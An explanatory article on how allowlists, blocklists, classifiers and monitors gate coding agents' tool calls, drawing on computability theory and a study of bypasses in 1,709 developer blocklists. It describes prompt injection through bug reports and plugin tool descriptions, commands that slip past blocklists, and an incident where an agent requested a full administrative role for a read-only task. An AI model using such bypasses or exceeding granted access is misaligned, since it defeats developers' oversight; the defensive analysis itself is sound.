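# Allowlists and blocklists for screening AI-generated code and tool calls before they run

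## What is screened, and how do the two kinds of list work?

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model proposes. Coding agents read and edit a software project's files and run commands on the machine that holds them. The model composes each action as it works, and a mistake or hostile text it has read can lead it to propose something harmful, such as deleting a folder or leaking a password. Developers therefore put a check, called a gate, between the proposal and its execution.

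Many gates use lists. An allowlist names what may run, and the gate blocks everything else or refers it to someone for a decision. A blocklist, or denylist, names what may not run, and the gate allows everything else or refers it for a decision. Older documents call these whitelists and blacklists. Problems arise with unlisted items, which match neither list and which coding agents produce constantly.

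### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a developer on a JavaScript project uses a terminal to ask an agent to fix a failing date-parsing test. The developer has also connected a plugin, an add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions. This one lets the agent read the team's issue tracker.

| Step | What happens | What a gate can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The issue-tracker plugin connects | The plugin and its descriptions of its tools |
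| 2 | The agent fetches the bug report and reads the test and the source file | Each tool call before it runs, each tool output afterwards |
| 3 | The agent writes a patch | The generated code |
| 4 | The agent proposes to install a date library that the patch needs | The tool call, and the package itself |
| 5 | The agent proposes `rm -rf build && npm test`, which deletes the folder of old build files and runs the tests again | The tool call, and the generated code, which runs here for the first time |
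| 6 | The agent reads the test results | The tool output |

Allowlists and blocklists screen generated code, plugins, tool calls and tool outputs. Packages such as the date library are grouped with plugins here, since both arrive from outside as finished software. A tool call is a structured request by the agent to run a command or use an outside service. A tool output is what the command or service returns.

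Users notice the screening when an agent makes a tool call. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands without a prompt if they only read files, but it prompts the developer before running `npm test`. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and add a rule allowing every command that starts with `npm test`, hand such decisions to an automatic classifier, or refuse.

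A plugin needs its own check because it can influence the agent before the agent has used it. Many plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the programs that offer them tools. According to an April 2026 Microsoft post, the agent's side receives a list of tool names, descriptions and parameters when it connects, and these go straight to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the plugin's server executes the request. The protocol has no built-in step where a policy could stop the call. A hostile server can hide instructions in a tool's description, and the model may follow them as though the developer had written them. Microsoft's own toolkit checks the tool descriptions before the model reads them, and also checks each call and each response.

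In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, in order to redirect what the agent does. For example, a stranger who can file a bug report like the one in step 2 can put instructions in it, and if the model follows them, it makes a tool call to carry them out. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode uses a probe to scan file contents, web pages and command output before they enter the model's context. If a text resembles a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on. A classifier later judges each action before it runs and can refuse it.

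Generated code also reaches a gate twice, first when the agent writes the patch to disk and again at step 5, when the test run executes it. At step 5, the gate receives the command `npm test`, the same command as before the patch existed, so a rule about commands cannot distinguish a test run with the patch from one without it.

### Opposite defaults

An allowlist and a blocklist differ only in how they treat items that appear on neither. Suppose the developer's allowlist covers the file-reading tools and `npm test`, and the blocklist covers `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without asking. (Both prohibitions appear among the sample rules in Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for the company's agent software.) Installing the date library is on neither list. A gate that enforces only the allowlist refuses it, and the fix stalls.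 This policy is called default deny. A gate that enforces only the blocklist follows a default permit policy and runs the installation, whatever the package contains.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, formally define a blocklist as a set of rules, each a function that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false. The list blocks a command if at least one rule returns true. It allows every other command, so it protects only against those its writers thought to cover. The rules also match the text of a command, but its effect shows only when it runs.

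Products commonly let the user choose the default. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three ways of enforcing the lists. Current agents offer the same three under new names.

| Unlisted item | Sedgewick and colleagues | Docker | Claude Code | Installing the date library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
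| Refuse | Whitelist enforcement | restricted | dontAsk | Does not happen |
| Ask | User prompting | balanced | Manual | Waits for the developer |
| Admit | Blacklist enforcement | autonomous | bypassPermissions | Goes ahead |

The last row still involves some screening. According to Anthropic, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks a tool even in bypassPermissions mode, which therefore works much like a pure blocklist. Sedgewick and colleagues describe an audit mode that logs what runs without blocking anything, for use while an organisation is still finding out what its lists have left out.

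Defaults can differ even within one product. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a feature still in beta, a tool runs without a prompt if no level of the configuration has a rule for it (default permit). But if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools at all (default deny).

### The three-list gate

Terminal agents, which work mostly through shell commands, generally combine the two lists. In the common design that Chen and Lin describe, the gate first checks a proposed command against the blocklist and blocks any match. It then checks the allowlist and lets any match run without review. All other commands fall on the ask-list, where a person or, in some newer designs, a second model decides each case. The reliability of those decisions needs separate study. The standing rule for `npm test` moves that command from the ask-list to the allowlist, and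 many allowlists grow this way.

The blocklist is applied before the allowlist so that no permission can override a prohibition. In Anthropic's example, a rule that blocks every command of a cloud provider's tool also blocks a harmless listing command that the user has explicitly allowed.

Products differ, however, in how they handle ask rules that a user writes by hand. Suppose a developer allows every command that starts with `git` but wants a prompt before `git push`, which sends the work to a shared server. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so it prompts. Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI's *Rules* covers, applies the strictest matching rule, so it prompts as well. Docker checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so the push runs without a prompt unless the developer narrows the allow rule. A user who copies the same three lists from one agent to another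 can therefore lose a safeguard.

The line in step 5, `rm -rf build && npm test`, is two commands, and the developer has approved only the second. Claude Code splits such a line at its operators. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and blocks the whole line if any part is on the blocklist. OpenAI's Codex does the same for simple chains of commands, but if a script contains variables, redirections or loops, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single command. In the example, both tools block the line because of `rm -rf build`, and the agent can then propose `npm test` alone.

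The program around the model applies all these rules, and nothing the model writes can change them. Written instructions are a weaker measure because they work only if the model follows them. Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against a setup that relied on safety instructions alone, and recorded a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and internal, and Microsoft offers a check outside the model as the alternative.

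### Misses and false blocks

A gate can let a harmful item through, which is called a miss (false negative), or block a harmless one, which is called a false block (false positive). Step 5 is a false block. There is good reason for the rule against `rm -rf`, but the old build folder it kept from being deleted was disposable.

Some invented numbers make the trade visible. Out of 100 tool calls, 10 are harmful. The blocklist matches 6 of the harmful calls and 2 harmless ones. The allowlist matches 68 harmless calls and 1 harmful one, say a test run that executes a bad patch. That leaves 23 unlisted calls, 3 harmful and 20 harmless. Under default permit the gate admits all 23:

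| | Gate refuses | Gate admits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 6 correct refusals | 4 misses |
| Harmless (90) | 2 false blocks | 88 correct admissions |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that get through, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that the gate refuses, here 2 of 90, or about 2%. If the default changes to deny and both lists stay the same, the 23 unlisted calls move to the left-hand column, and the gate has 1 miss (10%) and 22 false blocks (24%). A three-list gate asks someone about each of the 23 unlisted calls, so it has from 1 to 4 misses and from 2 to 22 false blocks, depending on how well that person answers.

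Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a gate works. Switching to default deny lowers it from 94% to 77%, even though the gate then stops 9 harmful calls instead of 6. A gate that admitted every call would score 90%, because nine in ten calls are harmless. Measuring either error rate also requires someone to sort the calls into harmful and harmless independently of the gate, and that is laborious for real agents.

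### Where the two defaults come from

The argument for default deny goes back to the 1960s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles under the name "fail-safe defaults". The chapter *Basic Principles of Information Protection* credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and states it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Default deny makes omissions easier to notice, because a missing permission causes a refusal in ordinary use and someone soon complains. A developer who leaves `npm test` off the allowlist, for example, finds out within a minute. If a blocklist omits a destructive command, the command is allowed to run and ordinary use gives no sign of the mistake, so the developer may not discover it until the command has done damage.

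Under the same chapter's principle of "complete mediation", the system must check every access, and designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A standing approval for `npm test` reuses an earlier result in this way.

Marcus Ranum, who had written firewall software in the 1990s, criticized the opposite habit of listing what is bad in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), calling it "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus product of the time knew more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer held about 30 legitimate applications, so he proposed listing the 30 and letting nothing else run. Executives objected that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to know every application on it. Ranum replied that a technology chief without even a vague idea of what the technology was doing could not plan its capacity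 or its security either. That is a fair answer for an office network, but his argument depends on the good things being few and staying the same from week to week.

Sedgewick and colleagues accepted that condition ten years later. They found application control more practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and warned that maintaining it requires dedicated staff.

### Code that nobody has seen before

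Application control checks software against a list of known attributes. The list can record a file's name or location, but these are weak evidence because an attacker can copy a name or place a file in a permitted folder. It can also record the publisher's digital signature or a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes whenever they do. Sedgewick and colleagues rate signature and hash together as generally the most accurate choice. However, a routine security fix gives a program a new hash, so application control may treat the updated program as unknown and block it. To reduce these delays, administrators can name trusted publishers, consult reputation services, or appoint "trusted updaters", programs whose files go onto the allowlist automatically.

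None of these methods helps with the patch in step 3. The agent has just created the file, so nobody has recorded its hash, and it has no reputation and no publisher except the agent. The developer could make the agent a trusted updater, but the allowlist would then effectively be default permit for whatever the agent writes, including code it writes because of an instruction in a bug report.

A milder form of the problem arose when application control was used on scripts. Some products can only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking the program that runs it. Coding agents routinely present the same all-or-nothing choice. An agent needs the JavaScript runtime to run a JavaScript project's tests, for example, but a list that allows the runtime without checking what it runs allows every JavaScript program.

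Terminal agents list requests, whereas older tools listed files. A pattern such as "anything that starts with `npm test`" covers commands that nobody has typed before, which a hash cannot do, but it checks only the words of the command, not the code that the command runs. Anthropic says that its deny rules cover the form in which the model usually writes a command and are not a security boundary around the program. For firmer enforcement, it refers users to a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes that a running program can reach.

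The date library and the issue-tracker plugin are easier to screen with the older methods because they have publishers, versions and hashes. For tool outputs, a list can name the source, such as the web domains from which an agent may fetch pages, but not the wording of the next bug report. Generated code has no source to check other than the model, and a list of safe programs would have to include programs that no one has written yet.

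## Why can safe outputs not be listed in advance?

Safe outputs cannot be listed in advance for three reasons. There are too many programs to write down, no procedure can find all the safe ones, and some actions are safe in one situation and harmful in another. Developers can mitigate each problem in a different way.

### Too many programs to write down

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few lines of code take about 50 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, strings of that length. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were a working program, there would still be 10¹⁵⁰ programs, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

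A bigger difficulty than storage is that a list of hashes, however long, cannot match a patch that the agent has only just written. Even if the developer then adds that patch's hash, the list will not match a second fix for the same bug that differs by one variable name.

Rules avoid this difficulty because a single rule, such as "Allow any program that only does arithmetic and prints the result", can cover infinitely many programs. The counting argument therefore shows that safe programs cannot all be listed individually, but it leaves open whether a rule could describe every safe program and no others. That question belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out.

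### Why no procedure can list every safe program

A simple safety policy might require that a program never perform a certain act X, such as overwriting a particular file, whatever input it receives. A procedure *decides* this policy if it correctly classifies any program as safe or unsafe in a finite time. A procedure *lists* the safe programs if it prints them one after another, possibly forever, eventually including every safe program and never including an unsafe one. Any procedure that decides the policy can be used to list the safe programs, by checking all possible programs in order of length and printing those that pass. The reverse does not hold in general, so the fact that no procedure can list the safe programs is a stronger result than the fact that no procedure can decide the policy.

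Both results derive from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains the proof with an imaginary procedure called HALTS that is always right. Someone could write a program that runs HALTS on its own code, then loops forever if HALTS returns "yes, it will finish" and finishes if HALTS returns "no". Either answer would be wrong, so HALTS cannot exist.

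Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program computes rather than how its text looks. No general procedure can decide which programs have such a property. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no method can determine for every program whether it will ever delete anything. Rice added that special methods will still exist for particular cases.

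Malware detection has the same limit. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered a detector D that examines any program's text and determines whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. He described a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as "not a virus". D is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing when D classifies it as a virus and infects other programs when D does not. No such detector can therefore be right about every program.

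Rice's theorem and Cohen's argument concern deciding. The stronger claim, that nobody can even list the programs that never perform X, has a short proof:

1. Take any program P and any input x. The aim is to find out whether P ever finishes on x.
2. Write a new program Q that ignores its own input, simulates P running on x, and then performs X.
3. If P itself attempts X, that happens only inside the simulation. The real X takes place only after the simulation has ended.
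4. So if P finishes on x, Q performs X and is unsafe. If P runs for ever, Q never gets as far as X and is safe.
5. Now suppose that some procedure L lists every safe program. Start L, and run P on x alongside it. If P finishes, that settles the matter. If P never finishes, Q is safe, so L prints Q after some finite time, and that settles it too.

One of the two outcomes in step 5 must occur, so L would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so L does not exist. Step 3 is easy to overlook. Evans handles it in his proof about viruses by redirecting everything P writes to a shadow copy of the file system, which disappears when P ends.

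A harmful step that follows a search of unknown length is enough to cause the same problem, even in a program that looks less contrived than Q. Suppose a script with unlimited memory checks each even number above 2 and overwrites the file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so anyone who put this script on a list of safe programs would be claiming to know that the conjecture is true.

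A procedure can list the unsafe programs, unlike the safe ones. It simulates the first program on the first input for one step, then the first two programs on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on without end. Whenever a simulated program performs X, the procedure prints that program's text. It eventually prints every unsafe program, because each one performs X on some input after a finite number of steps. Rice described this method for programs that produce a given number. He also proved that no procedure can list the programs that produce nothing, and his results imply that none can list the programs that never produce the given number.

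However, a gate cannot approve a program just because it is missing from the list of unsafe programs. One harmful run proves a program unsafe, but if Q is still missing from the list after a year, it may be safe or it may perform X in the next hour. Running Q for longer cannot rule out later harm.

### What can still be listed

The proof rules out a complete list of safe programs, but incomplete lists are still possible. They can be infinitely long and include programs that no one has written yet.

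One approach is to replace an undecidable policy with a stricter one that a procedure can decide. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) calls the stricter policy a conservative approximation and gives the example of a policy that a program must eventually finish. A checker can instead accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can simulate it for 100 steps on every possible input of 100 symbols. Every program the checker accepts satisfies the original policy, but it rejects harmless programs that need 101 steps.

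To prevent act X, the checker could accept only programs with no instruction that can perform X. This is practical in a language where such instructions are always visible in the text. But the checker would also reject a safe program whose only such instructions are in branches that never run.

A developer could also list the programs that can be proved safe. A formal proof is a finite text that a checker can verify line by line, so a procedure can go through all pairs of programs and candidate proofs and list each program that has a valid proof that it never performs X. Proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with its proof, depends on the same kind of check. But no procedure can list all the safe programs without also listing unsafe ones, so in any sound proof system some safe programs have no proof of safety. The developer could add a missing program by hand, but the new list would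 be incomplete for the same reason.

### Checks before a run and monitors during it

The impossibility proof concerns predicting what a program will do, but a system that watches the program run can sometimes enforce a policy without predicting. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes which policies such monitors can enforce. The monitors check each step before the program takes it and terminate the program if the step would break the policy. They have no information about what the program would do later or would have done on another input.

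Monitors can therefore enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, policies under which some identifiable bad thing must not happen. Such a policy meets three conditions: it applies to each run separately, nothing later in a run can undo a violation, and every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "Never performs X" meets all three. Nobody can predict whether Q will ever reach X, but a monitor does not have to, because it can let the simulation run and block X if the program tries to perform it.

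Monitors can also base decisions on what happened earlier in a run. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first it allows everything, and when the program reads a file it switches permanently to the second, in which it blocks sending. Reading and sending are each harmless on their own, so a list that checks one action at a time cannot express this policy. Schneider warned that the monitor's definition of sending must cover every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system.

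There are other policies that no such monitor can enforce. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this would block some harmless messages too. A monitor also cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid will receive the service, because stopping a program does not make it provide the service.

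Hamlen and colleagues matched the means of enforcement to classes of problems in computability theory. Static checks, which accept or reject a program before it runs, enforce exactly the decidable policies and can only approximate the rest. Run-time monitors can enforce at most the policies for which some procedure detects every violating program in finite time. (The technical name is co-recursively enumerable, or coRE.) The researchers also considered rewriting, in which a tool alters a program before it runs so that it can no longer break the policy. Four of their examples show how the methods differ:

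| Policy | Static check | Run-time monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

Rewriting works for the secret file because the tool does not have to determine whether a program would react to the file. The tool changes the program so that any folder listing the program requests leaves the file out. The program then cannot react to the file, and its behavior is unchanged if it would have ignored the file anyway.

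Detecting a violation is not always enough to enforce a policy. Hamlen and colleagues made this point in correcting earlier work that had treated the coRE policies as exactly the ones monitors can enforce. They describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the signal was false, the monitor can detect this only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then two programs have it. Static checks avoid this problem because they finish before the program starts. They also do not slow the program down, whereas monitors usually do.

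An agent's gate acts as a monitor for the agent's tool calls, but at best as a static check for the code those calls start. It inspects every call before the call runs and can keep a record of earlier ones, so it could enforce a ban on sending after reading. Once it has admitted `npm test`, however, the patched code runs without further interference unless something else, such as a sandbox, monitors that process. The limits on prediction therefore matter most for generated code.

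### Safe in one place, harmful in another

Many actions that agents take are harmful only in some contexts, unlike the cases so far, where the policy was precise and X was harmful wherever it occurred. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a code push, which is routine when it goes to the team's private repository but a leak when the same code goes to a public one.

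A safe command and an unsafe one can be identical. A plain `git push` takes its destination from the project's settings, and a setting on the hosting server determines whether that destination is public. If a colleague made the repository public overnight, a command that was safe the day before would leak the code. Even a procedure that could solve the halting problem could not detect this change from the command and the code, because neither shows whether the repository is public.

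It helps to look up the situation before an action runs. Anthropic says that the classifier in auto mode now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted before the push runs. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards changes not yet saved to the project's history, the classifier also receives the repository's current status, which gives it information about what would be lost. An allowlist could similarly permit pushes only to repositories that are private at the time. The entry would then describe both an action and its situation, and the gate would have to look up the situation each time.

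Some of the relevant facts, such as what the user wanted, are harder to look up. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because it did not match the request. Granting the same role might be correct if someone asked for an administrator account, so a list of approved roles would not be enough to decide without a record of what the user wanted.

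This difficulty is older than AI agents. Cohen observed that a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so detecting it by its behaviour requires first defining which uses are legitimate. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. It counts as a virus under his definition when it produces a new version of itself, although this is ordinary work for a compiler. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or something the owner knowingly accepted as a trade-off.

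Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about run-time detection. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) states that detecting a virus is undecidable both before and at run time, whereas Evans sees no theoretical reason why detectors that watch behaviour could not be perfect. They differ mostly on what the detector has to do. A monitor can reliably block a fixed act it can recognise, but Cohen wanted it to separate good from bad uses of the same act. For a compiler, this depends on whether the program being compiled is itself a virus. Evans also finds the難 difficulty in the definition, which must cover all malicious behaviour without preventing useful behaviour.

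Whether a tool output is safe also depends on who or what reads it and what that reader can do. Cohen argued that there is no fundamental distinction between information used as data and information used as a program, because its meaning depends on how something interprets it. A bug report that contains hidden instructions does nothing when a person reads it in an issue tracker, but it can redirect an agent.

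### Finite machines, restricted languages and useful programs

The computability argument assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states. If it runs without new input for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for real machines, as Evans acknowledges, but the check can take as many steps as the machine has states. His example, a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes (131,072 bits) of memory, has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with about 39,500 digits. (Evans's text gives 81 digits, which appears to be a slip.) A gate that has to answer while a developer waits cannot run a check that long.

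The objection does correct an overstatement, however. The theorems show that no check is right about every program, but not how often a good check is wrong about the programs that people and agents write. Evans points out that a detector could be correct nearly all the time. Rice's theorem is therefore no evidence that a particular scanner works badly, which only measurements can establish.

Another option is to make agents write in a restricted language in which every program is certain to finish. A checker can then find out what a program does on one particular input by running it in isolation, but whether the program is safe on all inputs is still undecidable. Given P and x from the proof above, we can write a program that receives a number n, simulates P on x for n steps, and performs X if P has finished by then. This program always finishes, but it avoids X for every n only if P never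 finishes on x, so a procedure that listed the safe programs in this language would again solve the halting problem. Rice had already shown that his theorem still holds for primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they begin.

Restricting what programs can do is more effective than restricting how long they can run. If a language has no operation for changing files, none of its programs can change a file, so they don't need to be checked for that. Cohen gives the extreme case of a system that can only display a file. He thought this might be practical for a fixed database or mail system but certainly not for software development, which is what coding agents are for. Languages that allow more than this, but less than a general-purpose language, can still be useful, depending on which operations a task needs.

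The strongest practical objection is that a developer needs a list of only the useful safe programs, and the proof does not rule out a list that happens to include them all. This is a reasonable hope for commands and packages, because a project's agent runs the same tests, searches the same folders and installs from the same catalogue day after day. Marcus Ranum based his case for allowlists on a similar example, an office computer with 30 applications.

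Generated code is less repetitive. The date-parsing patch was worth writing because the project did not already have it, and anyone able to list its exact text in advance would have had little need for the agent. A rule can still allow a patch that nobody foresaw. For example, it could allow any function that performs calculations on its inputs and does not access files or networks. Many patches to a date parser would pass this rule, but a patch to the project's file-saving code would fail, even though it might be just as harmless. No theorem determines how much useful work such rules allow, and the amount varies from project to project.

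### Harmful programs are also without number

Blocklists are incomplete too, because the set of harmful programs is also infinite. Anyone can turn a harmful program into a different one that does the same harm by adding a statement that has no effect, and can repeat this indefinitely. Cohen described a virus that inserts random statements into each copy of itself, and concluded that a single virus has a very large number of variations. Harmless programs can be varied in the same way. Rice made the more general point that infinitely many programs produce any given set of results, so if any program behaves in a given way, infinitely many do.

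A blocklist rule could try to cover a known virus and all its equivalents, but Cohen showed that no procedure can always tell whether two variants are equivalent. He also pointed out that, for any particular virus, some detection scheme still exists. His sample virus marked infected files with a certain number on the first line, so a scanner could look for that number. An attacker who knew about the scanner could change the number, and the defenders would then have to update the scanner.

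Any finite allowlist or blocklist of individual items therefore leaves out infinitely many programs that belong on it. Harmless programs missing from an allowlist become false blocks under default deny, and harmful programs missing from a blocklist become misses under default permit. A developer can eliminate one kind of error entirely by tolerating the other. Evans notes that a detector never misses a virus if it flags every program, and never raises a false alarm if it flags none. Which error a developer should prefer depends on how much harm each would cause.

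## How much do blocklists stop?

A blocklist with gaps may still stop most of what its author meant to block, so the size of the gaps matters more than their existence. In June 2026, Chen and Lin measured the gaps in 1,709 blocklists that developers had written for their coding agents. Of the lists that blocked one way of performing an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% left at least one other way open, depending on the kind of operation.

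### The text of a command and its effect

A blocklist rule matches only a command's text, so the developer's rule against `rm -rf` does not block the dozens of other commands on an ordinary Linux computer that can delete a file.

In one project that Chen and Lin examined, the developers had written six rules to keep the agent from reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. Each rule names a familiar program for displaying or searching text. The list still allows programs for copying or comparing files, which can display the same contents. Doing so uses a normal function in an unusual way and requires no security flaw.

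Lists from agent developers have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as language interpreters and shells. A command on this list goes to the model that judges actions, even if the user's allowlist would admit it. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a text-processing tool that comes with every Unix-like system and can also run other programs. They confirmed the gap in experiments and reported it to Anthropic.

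To compare commands by effect, Chen and Lin define an *operation* as a function o that takes the state of some part of the computer, such as its file system, and returns a new state. A command performs o if it turns a state s into o(s). Two commands that leave the computer in the same state therefore perform the same operation, however differently they work. The remaining definitions describe what a list does to an operation on a particular computer:

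- A list *blocks* an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it.
- It *fully blocks* the operation if it stops every command that performs it.
- It *incompletely blocks* the operation if it stops at least one such command and lets at least one other through. A command that gets through is a *bypass*.

(The paper's formula for a full block contains a stray negation, but its explanation in words agrees with the definition above.)

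Chen and Lin inferred each list writer's aims from what the list blocks, without interviewing the writers. They assumed that someone who wants to prevent an operation will name at least one command for it, and that writers keep their lists short because unnecessary rules get in the way of ordinary work. They did not count it as a failure when a list blocked no command for an operation.

### Testing commands on planted files

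Chen and Lin's tool, ShellSieve, finds out what a command can do in four steps:

1. A language model reads the command's documentation and proposes a way to make it perform one of seven file operations without help from other commands.
2. ShellSieve plants a test file in a sandbox and runs the command on it.
3. It checks the effect. For reading, a random marker from the planted file must appear in the command's output. For deletion, the file must be gone. For a change of permissions, the file must have the new permissions.
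4. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can revise its proposal, up to five times.

ShellSieve then compares what each command can do with what each list blocks. Only effects confirmed in the sandbox count, so the model's mistakes cannot create false bypasses. But the model can miss real bypasses, so the results are a lower bound. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which suggests that an attacker could afford to do the same.

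The lists came from public GitHub projects and contained 13,332 rules. 1,000 of the lists were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode (an open-source agent) and 136 for Codex. The share of incomplete lists was above 44.4% at every level of project popularity and above 46.2% for every agent. The most popular projects had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but only 11 projects were in this group, too few to show that their developers write better lists.

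### How many commands are missing

Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands an incomplete list would have to cover to block an operation fully on their test system:

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |
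| Change a file's permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Many commands can read a file because most programs that work with text have to open files, and many can display the contents. Few programs need to change a file's permissions. A blocklist is therefore more likely to work when only a few commands can produce the effect it is meant to block and those commands do little else.

Even when a blocklist is missing only a few commands, someone still has to add them. For the operation with the best results, 69.0% of the lists were still incomplete. For reading, adding the missing commands might do more harm than leaving them out, because a coding agent needs many of the 217 commands for its work. A developer could instead block any command that names the protected file, but a command can reach a file without naming it, for example by processing the whole folder.

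### Why authors leave gaps

One possible reason blocklists miss commands is that their authors don't know every command. Chen and Lin tested this by ranking commands by popularity among users of Debian, a version of Linux. For six of the seven operations, less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses. For the seventh, deletion, popularity made almost no difference.

Authors may also deliberately leave multi-purpose commands off a list because they need them for legitimate work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin treat this as confirmation that the omissions are deliberate, but a command with several functions has more chances to get past each list, so it would get past more lists even if every author had overlooked it.

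They rejected the idea that bypasses mostly rely on functions hidden behind a command's apparent purpose. They judged apparent purpose from the TLDR pages, which are short community-written summaries of each command's common uses. Among commands whose page mentioned an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Many gaps therefore involve functions that anyone can look up. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a command whose page mentions deletion is more likely to be able to delete files in the first place.

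### What the study leaves out

The study covers one reference system, Debian 13.5 with its standard tools. A developer's computer usually has more software, and so more possible bypasses. Chen and Lin left out network operations, such as sending data to a stranger, because these are harder to simulate. They also tested each command on its own, so the count does not include scripts that an agent writes for itself. A list that misses one obscure command counts as incomplete, just as a list that misses two hundred does.

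The results apply more to attacks than to accidents. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the list, which often sits in the project's repository, and who can dictate the agent's commands through prompt injection. This attacker needs only one harmful command that the list misses. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably use a familiar command that the list catches, but the study did not measure how often blocklists prevent that kind of damage.

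### Looking for known flaws in generated code

Rules about commands do not cover the patch that `npm test` executes, but a gate can check the patch with a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The analyser then works as a blocklist, because it reports code that matches a known kind of flaw and lets the rest pass.

Simple analysers look for patterns. Bandit breaks Python programs into their grammatical parts and searches them for risky constructions, such as a call that executes text as code. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. CodeQL also traces data through a program, for example from a web form into a database query, where untrusted input could change what the query does. These tools mainly find mistakes that an attacker could exploit later, so the studies below measure how well they detect insecure code, not code that does damage as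 soon as it runs.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each task invited one particular weakness, and 39% of the programs contained the weakness their task invited. CodeQL missed 66% of these insecure programs and Semgrep missed 46%. The paper's figures imply that CodeQL falsely flagged about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep about 32%. Blocking only the programs that both tools flagged would wrongly block about 6% of the secure programs and miss 70% of the insecure ones. Some of the blocks counted as wrong may have been correct, because the reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task invited.

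Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of program. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs from three models and three sets of tasks. For the most capable model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Set of tasks | Insecure programs missed | Secure programs flagged |
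|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus: short tasks aimed at common weaknesses | 206 of 215 (96%) | 3 of 132 (2%) |
| BaxBench: web server applications | 46 of 68 (68%) | 35 of 98 (36%) |
| RiskyPy: tasks chosen because analysers flag the solutions | 6 of 96 (6%) | 99 of 115 (86%) |

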